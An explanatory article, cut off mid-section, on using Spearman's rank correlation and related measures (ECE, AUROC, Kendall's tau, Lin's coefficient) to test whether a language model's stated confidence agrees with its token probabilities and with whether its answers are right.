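# Spearman Rank Correlation as a Test of Whether a Model's Confidence Is Informative

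## What a confidence signal is and what can be asked of it

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ, or rho) is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers agree in how they rank the same items. It is 1 when the two orders match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Researchers use it to test whether a large language model's stated confidence tends to rise with the probability it assigns internally to its answer, and whether either number tends to be higher when the answer is right.

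A confidence signal is any number used to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be right. Such numbers matter because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the text alone does little to help users tell them apart.

### From one answer to two numbers

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a single character) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary coming next, called the token probability. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra into one of four categories. The token "Art" had a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. Companies usually report the natural logarithm of these values (about −0.028 for "Art"), which the exponential function converts back into a probability.

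A multiple-choice question shows how a token probability can measure confidence. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, "Where would you be concerned about finding a cavity?" and gave it five lettered options. The prompt ended with "Answer:" so that the next token would be a letter. GPT-4 chose E, "teeth".

To get a number for that choice, Kumar and colleagues read the probabilities of the tokens that could stand for each option. A letter can appear as more than one token (a capital or a small "e", for instance), so they took the most probable version for each option. They then divided the chosen option's probability by the sum over all five. If E had a probability of 0.66 and the other four options totaled 0.30, the result would be 0.66 / 0.96, or about 0.69, which is the value they report for this question. This is internal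 confidence, a confidence signal that comes from the model's output probabilities rather than from anything it writes about itself.

Kumar and colleagues then used a second prompt to ask GPT-4 how certain it was of the answer. The prompt presented the question, the options and the answer as the work of "a language model", without telling GPT-4 that the answer was its own. It offered six phrases, from "very certain" down to "very uncertain", and GPT-4 picked "very certain". Kumar and colleagues had decided in advance to score that phrase as 1.0 and each phrase below it 0.2 lower, so GPT-4's expressed confidence was 1.00. Papers also call expressed confidence verbalized or linguistic confidence.

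There are other ways to get both numbers. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model give a score from 0 to 10 along with its answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) ask for a best guess and a probability between 0 and 1. When the answer runs over several tokens, they take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers don't score low merely because of their length. In the method described by Steyvers and Peters (2025) in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, the researcher asks the model in a second prompt whether its answer is true, then compares the probabilities of the tokens "true" and "false". This still counts as internal confidence, even though the model is asked for a judgment, because the number comes from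 the token probabilities.

A token probability measures how strongly the model favors one continuation over others, which can differ from the chance of being right. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) explains the problem for machine translation, where two synonyms may split the probability between them, so that each looks doubtful although either would be correct. The probability can also be too high. In OpenAI's guide, a model had to judge whether a short biography of Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer a question in full. It answered "True" with a probability of 99.59% for a question that the biography covered only in part. It therefore goes too far to treat internal confidence as what the model really thinks and expressed confidence as a more or less honest report of it. Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat internal confidence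 as one measurable channel and not as the true level of uncertainty.

### Three questions about five answers

For the cavity question, the two signals are 0.69 and 1.00. One question can't show whether that difference matters. GPT-4 might output "very certain" for every question, or only when its internal confidence is above 0.6. To distinguish these possibilities, we need many questions, with one row for each. Here is an invented example with five questions.

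| Answer | Internal confidence | Expressed confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | yes |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 | no |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.85 | yes |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | no |

Zhang and colleagues separate three questions about such a table: whether the two signals rise and fall together from answer to answer (association), whether they are close in value (magnitude agreement), and whether a signal matches how often the answers are right (calibration).

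Both columns fall from the top row to the bottom, so their association by rank is perfect and ρ is 1. Their magnitudes agree poorly, differing by 0.21 on average and by 0.40 in the last row. Zhang and colleagues measure this difference by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, which is 0.54 here. Two signals can also be close in magnitude but ordered differently. If internal confidence in three answers were 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 and expressed confidence were 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the signals would differ by at most 0.02, but their orders would be exactly opposite.

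Neither calculation uses the last column, so two signals can agree with each other and both be misleading. If every "yes" and "no" in the table were swapped, the association would still be perfect, but the model would be wrong on the two answers where both signals are highest.

Calibration does involve the last column. A signal is calibrated when answers given confidence c are right a fraction c of the time:

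P(right | confidence = c) = c

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer with confidence 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.8 was the wrong number. In the table, three of the five answers are right (60%), while internal confidence averages 0.69 and expressed confidence averages 0.90. Both are too high overall, but expressed confidence is too high by much more.

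The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If the two most confident answers form one group and the other three form a second, internal confidence averages 0.875 in the first group, where every answer is right, and about 0.57 in the second, where one in three is. The gaps are about 0.13 and 0.23, and the ECE is 0.19. The same steps give 0.32 for expressed confidence.

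Five answers are far too few for a reliable ECE, and the value depends on how they are grouped. With all five in a single group, the ECE of internal confidence drops to 0.09, because underconfidence at the top of the confidence range cancels overconfidence at the bottom.

### Placing right answers above wrong ones

Expressed confidence has a worse ECE than internal confidence, but the two sort these answers equally well. A confidence signal's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination. Psychologists, who studied it in people first, call it resolution or metacognitive sensitivity.

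A common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as one half. The table has three right answers and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In five of them, the right answer has higher confidence. In the sixth, answer 4 is right but has lower confidence than answer 3, which is wrong. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, for both signals. A signal unrelated to correctness scores 0.5 on average.

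AUROC depends only on the order of a signal's values. Grimbly (2026) points out in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that recalibrating a signal with a strictly increasing function therefore cannot improve its AUROC, however much it improves the ECE.

Good calibration and good discrimination can each occur without the other. Suppose the model had stated 0.60 for all five answers. They would form one group with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 60%, so the ECE would be zero. Every right–wrong pair would be a tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5. Grimbly gives the same example with 30% confidence and 30% accuracy. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which someone has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration because they report 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one.

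A confidence signal is informative when knowing its value changes the probability that the answer is right. The constant 0.60 is uninformative despite its perfect ECE, because a user who sees it learns nothing beyond the model's overall accuracy. The 100%-and-99% signal is fully informative to a user who has learned how to read it. A calibrated signal that takes more than one value is always informative, since answers at 0.9, for example, are right more often than answers at 0.5.

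If a higher confidence never goes with a lower chance of being right, a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.5 is uninformative. Servajean and Servajean write that zero metacognitive sensitivity makes a score "entirely uninformative", which is nearly right if AUROC is the measure of sensitivity, but needs this condition. For example, suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and two wrong answers both have 0.7. The AUROC is 0.5, yet anyone who knew the pattern could pick out the wrong answers every time. A signal with an AUROC well below 0.5 is also informative to anyone who knows to reverse its ranking.

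### What a decision needs

A confidence signal is for people who must decide whether to trust an answer, filter it out, or have the system abstain and pass the question to a person. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for developers who use Google's models, Dong (2025) suggests accepting a classification only when its probability is above a level such as 90%, and flagging it for human review when the two most likely labels have similar probabilities.

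Which property matters depends on the rule for accepting answers. Suppose a team accepts every answer in the table with a confidence of at least 0.75. Answers 1 and 2 pass by internal confidence, and both are right. All five pass by expressed confidence, but two are wrong. If the team instead has time to check three of every five answers and accepts the two most confident unchecked, both signals select answers 1 and 2. Accepting the most confident share of answers requires only the order, while using a fixed threshold also requires either that the confidence values match the chance of being right or that the threshold be tuned on past answers that someone has checked.

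Calibration matters most when a person reads the number directly. A doctor who hears "90% sure" will weigh it against the harm of a mistake, and if that harm is serious enough, the difference between 90% and 60% determines what the doctor does. Knowing only which answers are more confident than others doesn't help with that decision. It is more useful to a system that must choose where to direct effort, such as which answers to check with a web search or attempt again.

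Zhang and colleagues note that many deployed systems do not give users internal signals such as token probabilities, so users have only the confidence expressed in the model's output. It therefore matters in practice whether expressed confidence can substitute for internal confidence.

### What to compare confidence with

A rank correlation needs two lists. One is a confidence signal, and researchers choose the other from three main candidates.

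A confidence signal can be compared with another confidence signal. Kumar and colleagues compare internal with expressed confidence, call the match "confidence-probability alignment" and measure it with Spearman's ρ. This comparison needs no answer key, so it can be made even on questions whose answers nobody knows, but it cannot show whether either signal is informative. Kim and Kang state the rule that both scores, and the correctness label if there is one, must refer to the same answer to the same question. It is easy to break this rule, for example by using the token probability of the reference answer when the model gave a different one.

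Comparing a model's confidence with whether its answers are right tests whether the confidence signal is informative. This requires an answer key and a grading rule. Grading gives each answer a score of 1 for right or 0 for wrong, so most scores are tied, which affects how large Spearman's ρ can get.

The remaining candidate is a list of scores that can fall between right and wrong. A summary or a long explanation is seldom entirely right or wrong, so researchers score it by its overlap with a reference text or by human ratings. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, argue that there seems to be no principled way to choose a threshold for dividing such scores into right and wrong. They start from a weaker requirement, that higher confidence should go with higher quality on average. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) scores a reply by the fraction of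 instructions it satisfies, or a program by the fraction of tests it passes, and asks the model for its confidence in that same fraction.

An estimated probability of success is also a confidence signal. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes confidence in a single response from confidence that the model can answer the question at all. The target for the second kind is the share of right answers over infinitely many tries, which in practice is estimated from a limited number. If 15 tries out of 20 succeed, the estimate is 0.75. A confidence of 0.75 would then match the model's estimated success rate on the question, even though each try is scored 0 or 1.

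## How Spearman's coefficient is computed and why it is chosen

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on ranks instead of raw values. Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 for variables that researchers cannot measure as quantities (Hauke and Kossowski, 2011, *Comparison of values of Pearson's and Spearman's correlation coefficients*).

For a set of pairs (x, y) with averages x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's coefficient is

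r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A pair of values adds to the numerator when both are above their averages or both are below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other below. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Pearson's r reaches 1 only when all the points lie on a rising straight line.

To get ρ, one ranks each list separately, giving 1 to the lowest value, and puts the ranks into this formula in place of x and y. Items with the same value share a midrank, the average of the ranks they would have taken. Ranking from the highest value down gives the same ρ, as long as both lists are ranked in the same direction.

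### Eight answers by hand

Here is an invented example with eight answers. The last two columns hold the difference between each answer's two ranks, d, and its square.

| Answer | Internal confidence | Expressed confidence | Internal rank | Expressed rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
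| 4 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 5 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three answers with an expressed confidence of 0.95 occupy ranks 6, 7 and 8, so each gets the average, 7. The two at 0.90 occupy ranks 4 and 5, so each gets 4.5, and the two at 0.80 occupy ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5.

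Both columns of ranks average 4.5. The squared deviations from that average add up to 42 for internal confidence and 39 for expressed confidence. Multiplying each answer's two deviations together and adding up the products gives 34.5. So

ρ = 34.5 / √(42 × 39) = 0.852

If a model expresses the same confidence in every answer, one of the two sums under the root is zero and ρ is undefined. Some software then returns an error or a blank, which a researcher shouldn't record as a correlation of zero.

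### The shortcut formula

Many textbooks and papers print a shorter formula:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It comes from the full one by a few steps of algebra. Without ties, each list of ranks contains the whole numbers from 1 to n exactly once. Their squared deviations from the average therefore always have the same total, S = n(n² − 1)/12, whatever order they come in. Since the two lists also have the same average, d is the difference between an item's two deviations as well as between its two ranks. Squaring that difference and adding up over all items gives

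Σd² = S + S − 2P

where P is the sum of the products of the deviations, the top of Pearson's fraction. The bottom of the fraction is √(S × S), or simply S. Hence

ρ = P/S = 1 − Σd²/(2S) = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

The derivation of the shortcut fails at its first step when there are ties, because midranks lie closer together than the ranks they replace. In the example, Σd² is 12 and the shortcut gives 1 − 72/504, or 0.857. This assumes that the squared deviations from the mean rank sum to 42 in both lists, but for the expressed ranks they sum to only 39. The resulting error of 0.005 hardly matters, but the error can become large when many answers share a few values. Kumar and colleagues give the shortcut formula although their scale of expressed confidence has just six levels. Computing Pearson's r on the midranks is correct with or without ties, and common statistical software does it that way.

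### Four reasons for using ranks

The best reason to use ranks is that some confidence signals have only an order. "Very certain" is above "fairly certain", but nobody knows by how much. Suppose the model in the example had picked from four phrases instead of stating four different numbers. Scoring the phrases 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives a Pearson's r of 0.874 with internal confidence, while scoring them 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 gives 0.836. The researcher's choice of scores changes r even though the model's output is the same. ρ is 0.852 under either scoring. It still depends on the order of the phrases, which is a matter of judgment when a scale includes phrases as close as "moderately certain" and "somewhat certain".

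Because ρ depends only on rank order, it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, meaning one that always turns a larger value into a larger value. Researchers can express internal confidence as a probability p, its logarithm, or its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Pearson's r between internal confidence and the expressed confidence in the table is 0.867 for the probability, 0.882 for the logarithm and 0.801 for the log-odds. ρ is 0.852 for all three.

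Medical researchers have spent effort on differences of this kind. Rudvik and Månsson (2018), in *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, studied indices that doctors use instead of a slow and costly laboratory test. Two popular indices, HOMA-IR and QUICKI, apply different formulas to the same two blood measurements, fasting glucose and fasting insulin. Some studies found that QUICKI correlated better with the laboratory test, and others found that HOMA-IR did. Rudvik and Månsson point out that each index is a strictly monotonic function of the other, so their Spearman correlations with any third measure must be identical except for the sign. Likewise, a study that used Pearson's r and found log-probabilities "better aligned" with expressed confidence than plain probabilities would have found only a difference in the shape of the relation.

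The invariance holds only when the same transformation applies to every answer's probability. Correcting for length can change the ranking because the correction depends on the number of tokens. For example, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.60 ranks above a four-token answer whose token probabilities multiply to 0.50, but taking the geometric mean per token raises the long answer to 0.84 and reverses the order. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options can also reorder answers, because that total differs from question to question. A paper that reports ρ therefore still has to include how internal confidence was computed.

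Having signals in different units, such as a probability and a score from 0 to 10, is not a reason to choose Spearman's coefficient over Pearson's r. Dividing every score by 10 leaves Pearson's r unchanged, because the formula already divides by the spread of each list. Different units are, however, a reason not to subtract one signal from the other.

The remaining reason is that when token probabilities bunch near 1, with a few far below, those few can dominate Pearson's r. In the eight answers, the last one contributes 48% of the numerator of Pearson's r, against 36% when the same formula is applied to ranks. The drawback of ranking is that it treats the step from 0.98 to 0.99 as equal to the step from 0.30 to 0.96 if no other answer lies within either step. Two invented sets of five answers show both effects.

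| Set | Internal confidence | Expressed confidence | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.90, 0.97, 0.99, 0.999 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.20 | 0.99 | 0 |

In set A, the answers have the same order on both signals, but the relation is curved, so r falls short of 1 and ρ is the better summary. In set B, the last answer is clearly doubtful on both signals, but the other four, whose internal confidences are only 0.03 apart, come in opposite orders. For catching doubtful answers, ρ = 0 is misleading and Pearson's 0.99 is closer to the truth, though 0.99 is misleading for choosing the best of the four strong answers.

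The two coefficients can also differ on real data. Hauke and Kossowski compared population density with industrial employment across 373 Polish districts and found a Pearson's r slightly below zero and a Spearman's ρ of 0.25. It helps to draw a scatter plot before choosing between the coefficients, because the plot usually shows why they differ.

### Pearson's coefficient does not require normal data

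Kumar and colleagues also chose Spearman's coefficient because, they write, Pearson's requires normally distributed variables and token probabilities are not normal. This belief about Pearson's coefficient is common well beyond research on language models. *The Spatial and Temporal Distribution of Bigeye Tuna and Yellowfin Tuna*, a 2026 fisheries paper, lists a bivariate normal distribution among three conditions that data must meet for Pearson's coefficient. The paper's data failed a normality test, so it used Spearman's coefficient instead.

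The formula for r does not assume a normal distribution. It works for any two lists of numbers that are not constant, and the result describes how closely the points follow a straight line. Rudvik and Månsson explain that the standard significance tests and confidence intervals do assume that the pairs come from a bivariate normal distribution. *Function of Cancer Associated Genes*, which applies several association tests to genetic data, notes that the usual t test for r holds approximately for other distributions when the sample is large enough. A permutation test, which compares the observed r with the values obtained by shuffling one list, does not require normality.

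The belief that Pearson's r requires normally distributed data may date back to Karl Pearson's own 1896 paper, since Hauke and Kossowski describe normality as one of its important assumptions. *Raiders of the Lost Correlation*, a guide for medical researchers, corrects this belief with a table of whole numbers and their powers up to the tenth. Most of the columns are far from normal, yet Pearson's r still shows that they rise together. Spearman's ρ between the columns is exactly 1, and the guide recommends it for such data because the relation is monotonic and curved.

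The shape of the data is a poor guide to which correlation test to use. In *Myths About Linear and Monotonic Associations*, van den Heuvel and Zhan (2022) give families of distributions with a curved, monotonic relation in which Pearson's r is the better choice for testing whether two variables are related at all. They also give a family with a linear relation in which the rank coefficients do better. For describing a relation rather than testing for one, ρ is the right coefficient when the question is about order.

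### Kendall's tau-b

Spearman's is not the only coefficient that depends on order alone. Kendall's tau (τ), which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, works on pairs of items. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same item higher, and discordant if they put different items higher. If either list ties the two items, the pair is neither. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among N = n(n − 1)/2 in total, the basic version, tau-a, is (C − D)/N. Tau-b adjusts for ties:

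τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − Tx)(N − Ty))

Here Tx and Ty are the numbers of pairs tied in each list. The eight answers make 28 pairs, of which 21 are concordant, 2 are discordant and 5 are tied in expressed confidence. Tau-a is therefore 19/28, or 0.68, and tau-b is 19/√(28 × 23), or 0.75.

Whether to use tau-a or tau-b depends on what a tie means. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, explain that tau-a suits the case where one list is the true order and an observer who ties two items has failed to tell them apart. Tau-b suits the case where two observers rank the items and neither ranking is the true order, as when comparing internal confidence with expressed confidence.

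Tau has a plainer meaning than ρ. If we draw two of the eight answers at random, the signals order them the same way 75% of the time and in opposite ways 7% of the time, and tau-a is the difference between these two probabilities. Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics*, points out that Spearman's coefficient has no such interpretation as a difference between probabilities. Tau-b has one indirectly, as the geometric mean of two such differences, one for the pairs that internal confidence separates (19/28) and one for the pairs that expressed confidence separates (19/23).

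The coefficients also weigh errors differently. Tau counts the pairs that are out of order, while ρ squares the distance by which each item is out of place. If two signals rank eight answers identically and the highest and lowest are then swapped in one list, 13 of the 28 pairs become discordant and tau drops from 1 to 0.07. ρ drops further, to −0.17, because the two swapped answers have each moved seven places.

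A tau from one paper and a ρ from another are therefore not on the same scale. Hauke and Kossowski cite an inequality for large samples, −1 ≤ 3τ − 2ρ ≤ 1, which allows ρ to be as low as 0.25 when tau is 0.5. When both are positive, ρ is more often the larger, as in the eight answers. Newson prefers tau, partly because its confidence intervals are more reliable, and attributes much of Spearman's original appeal to the ease of computing it by hand. Hand computation is no longer necessary, so the main argument left for ρ is that earlier papers on model confidence used it, and a new result that also uses it is easier to compare with theirs.

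### Why a high correlation is not agreement

If a model always stated half its internal confidence, the two numbers would differ whenever its internal confidence was above zero, yet ρ and Pearson's r would both be 1. Bland and Altman (1986) made this point in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* with the example of skinfold calipers, which measure a double layer of fat. Caliper readings correlate perfectly with the same readings halved, but nobody could use the two interchangeably.

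In Bland and Altman's main example, seventeen people blew into two devices that measure how fast a person can breathe out, a large meter and a mini meter. Pearson's r between the readings was 0.94. On average the devices differed by only 2.1 liters per minute, but the differences had a standard deviation of 38.8. They defined the "limits of agreement" as the average difference plus and minus two standard deviations, a range that should hold about 95% of differences if they are normally distributed. The mini meter could read about 80 liters per minute below the large one or 76 above it, which they judged unacceptable for clinical use.

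They also showed that a correlation depends on how widely the sample varies. Among people with a flow below 500 liters per minute, r was 0.88, and among the others it was 0.90. Both are lower than the 0.94 for everyone, but it would be absurd to say that the devices agreed less well in each group than in the whole sample.

The eight answers behave in the same way. Their ρ is 0.85 overall, but 0.26 among the four with the highest internal confidence and 0.63 among the other four. Adding very easy and very hard questions to a test can therefore raise ρ without any change in the model. The two signals are closest in value where ρ is lowest. They differ by at most 0.07 in the top four answers, whereas expressed confidence is 0.28 to 0.30 higher than internal confidence in the last three. The limits of agreement for all eight, −0.19 to 0.42 (expressed minus internal), don't show this pattern.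 Plotting each difference against the average of the two measurements, as Bland and Altman advise, would show it.

A single number for agreement in value is the concordance correlation coefficient, usually called Lin's, from *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). It measures how closely the points follow the 45-degree line on which both readings are equal:

ρc = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

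Here s_xy is the covariance of the two lists (the average product of their deviations), and s_x² and s_y² are their variances. A gap between the averages makes the denominator larger, and a difference in spread makes it larger relative to the covariance. For the eight answers, ρc is 0.49, far below the ρ of 0.85. For the model that always states half its internal confidence, with the same eight internal values, ρc is 0.22.

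Comparing two signals by value makes sense only if both are meant to be on the same scale. Rudvik and Månsson don't expect their cheap indices to match the laboratory test in value, because the units differ. A model's confidence phrases can't be expected to match its internal probability in value either, so a rank correlation is the natural choice for them. When a model states a probability, it is at least meaningful to ask whether that number matches the internal one.

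Lin's coefficient still depends on the spread of the data. It is −1, the worst possible score, for the three answers in the previous section whose signals were nearly equal in value but ran in opposite orders. A report should therefore also give the differences between the signals, in the units of the scale.

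## Comparing internal with expressed confidence

To correlate internal with expressed confidence, a researcher has to decide which answer both measures refer to, where to read that answer's token probability, how to ask the model for its stated confidence, and which answers to pool when computing Spearman's ρ. Each decision can change ρ even when the model stays the same.

### The first results

Kumar and colleagues gave six models five sets of multiple-choice questions on common sense, riddles and science, including the cavity question. They computed one ρ for each model on each question set.

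| Question set | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-001 | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| QASC | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| RiddleSense | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ARC | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

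The first four models are OpenAI's, newest first. The oldest, a version of GPT-3, shows no association worth the name, while GPT-4 shows a moderate one on every set. For continuous signals with a bivariate normal distribution, a ρ of 0.42 means that both signals put two random answers in the same order about 64% of the time, against 50% for unrelated signals. Kumar and colleagues offer the working hypothesis that training on human feedback, which text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 received, has something to do with the better match. The table can't test this, because the models differ in other ways too. (Kumar and colleagues mark every value as statistically significant, even the 0.00.)

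The low values for Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, both small open models, partly reflect trouble with the task itself. Phi-2 once replied with four of the confidence phrases in a row, and Zephyr sometimes repeated the answer options instead of choosing a phrase. Such replies contain no expressed confidence to rank, so a study needs to state how many there were and how they were handled.

### One answer, two numbers

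The internal and expressed confidence must describe the same answer. The algorithm that Kumar and colleagues print does not guarantee this, because it takes the largest of the option probabilities, which belongs to the model's answer only if the model picked its most probable option. A model that chooses its tokens partly at random may write B although E was more probable. The internal number then describes E, while the confidence phrase describes B.

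Kim and Kang measured the effect of using the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer. The average token score fell from 0.732 to 0.273, but its AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. This is because the reference answer comes from the answer key, and models gave it an average score of 0.460 when their own answer was right and 0.105 when it was wrong. Users have no answer key for a new question, so this AUROC overstates how well any score they can compute could detect errors.

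Researchers can keep the answer fixed by asking for the answer and the confidence in a single reply, or by quoting the answer in a second prompt. If the second prompt leaves the answer out, the model may rate a different answer without stating it. *Confidence Under the Hood* quotes the answer in a second prompt but does not tell the model who wrote it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also uses a second prompt, but tells the model that it gave the answer earlier, and offers ten phrases from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

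### The text before the answer

A token's probability depends on the text before it. The same answer has a different probability after a bare question than after a page of instructions, so there is no single value for the model's internal confidence in it until the researcher chooses the preceding text.

Kim and Kang tested how much this matters in 20 settings, pairing each of five open models with each of four question sets. Each model gave a short answer and a probability that the answer was right in one reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and had the model compute the probability of the same answer when it followed different texts.

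When the answer followed only the question and the word "Answer:", the token score had an average AUROC of 0.568, not much better than guessing. When the answer followed the prompt that had produced it, the average was 0.757, and the AUROC was higher in all 20 settings. Stated confidence was the same in both cases and had an AUROC of 0.702. On average, then, stated confidence sorted answers better than the token score did with the first text, but worse with the second.

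AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so that order must have changed. Any rank correlation between token scores and stated confidence therefore also depends on the text. Kim and Kang don't report ρ between the two signals, but an example with five invented answers shows how large the effect can be.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Token score after the bare question | Token score after the prompt that produced the answer |
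|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Stated confidence has a ρ of −0.10 with the first column of token scores and 0.90 with the second.

Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which one was responsible. In each row below, the answer comes right after "Guess:".

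| Instruction before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| A request for a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| The confidence prompt without its request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| The full confidence prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Asking for a short guess produces the largest gain, probably because a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence. It then gives a low probability to opening with the name alone, even when it is sure of the name, so the token score reflects both its confidence in the answer and its usual answer format. Asking for a probability raised the scores but barely changed how well they ranked the answers.

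The effect also appeared in four larger models, the biggest with 72 billion parameters. It was less consistent in base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Their AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. With multiple-choice questions, where both prompts already call for a single-letter answer, the AUROC gap between the signals changed by only 0.043 on average, and much of that came from one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Kumar and colleagues measured the letter's probability in the prompt that produced it, so their results are probably less affected by this problem than results on free-text answers.

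Zhang and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether asking for confidence changes the probabilities of the answer options, by running their classification tasks with and without the request. Accuracy didn't change. In base models, removing the request raised the average probability of the chosen option slightly, from 0.57 or 0.60 (depending on the prompt) to 0.62. In instruction-tuned models, it made no significant difference. These results suggest that the request has little effect on the average probability, but the ranking of the answers could change even if the average doesn't.

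No text is a neutral choice for measuring internal confidence, so Kim and Kang advise choosing one that matches how the score will be used. If the score will decide whether a model gives its answer to a user, the researcher should measure it in the prompt that produces the answer. A paper should print that prompt in full, including the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), and describe where the answer starts and how the token probabilities were combined. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve earlier studies that used fifteen methods in total, and found that for four of the methods, the studies did not clearly state the text in which the internal signal was measured. Two published values of ρ may therefore differ because of prompts that nobody can reconstruct.

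### How the model is asked

Kumar and colleagues considered three features for their confidence prompt: using phrases instead of numbers, listing the answer options again, and presenting the answer as someone else's. They tested combinations on text-davinci-003 and concluded that all three together worked best. Their results support this only weakly. The full combination had the highest ρ on two of the five question sets. Its average over all five was 0.31, the same as a plain numerical scale, while phrases alone and phrases with the options listed both averaged 0.32. With the same model and the full prompt, ρ was 0.35 on RiddleSense and 0.25 on ARC in the main results, but 0.30 and 0.21 in the prompt comparison. Differences of a few hundredths between prompts shouldn't count for much, since repeating the same prompt can also produce them.

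Other changes to the prompt have larger effects. Base models need worked examples to learn the format, and each example contains a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues found that two examples with the same score made the model's own scores bunch together, which lowered their association with internal confidence. Examples with close but different scores, such as 5 and 6, worked better. Very high example scores shifted the model's scores toward 8, 9 and 10.

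They also tested three models with remarks placed before the questions. Praise for earlier answers raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10. Criticism raised it to 8.61, and irrelevant remarks, including nonsense about a conversation with a toaster, raised it to 8.65. The average Pearson correlation between stated and internal confidence fell from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Telling the model to make its score reflect its output probabilities didn't improve the correlation, which was 0.22, not significantly different from the original. It seems that a prompt can easily change how confident a model sounds in ways unrelated to its output probabilities.

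The wording of a supplied answer also affects stated confidence. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several accepted forms of each answer. When Kim and Kang supplied the standard form instead of the first alternative on the list, stated confidence rose by 0.114 on average, although both were correct. Replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the right one raised confidence by only 0.056 across all four question sets. A study that measures confidence in supplied answers therefore has to report the exact strings.

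### Single answers and group averages

A researcher comparing internal with expressed confidence must choose what counts as one item in the correlation. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, calculated the correlation in two ways on the same data. They asked four models short factual questions and had them add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They measured internal confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The question sets included Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, "Parent", which asks for the parents of celebrities, and "Child", which asks for a child of those parents.

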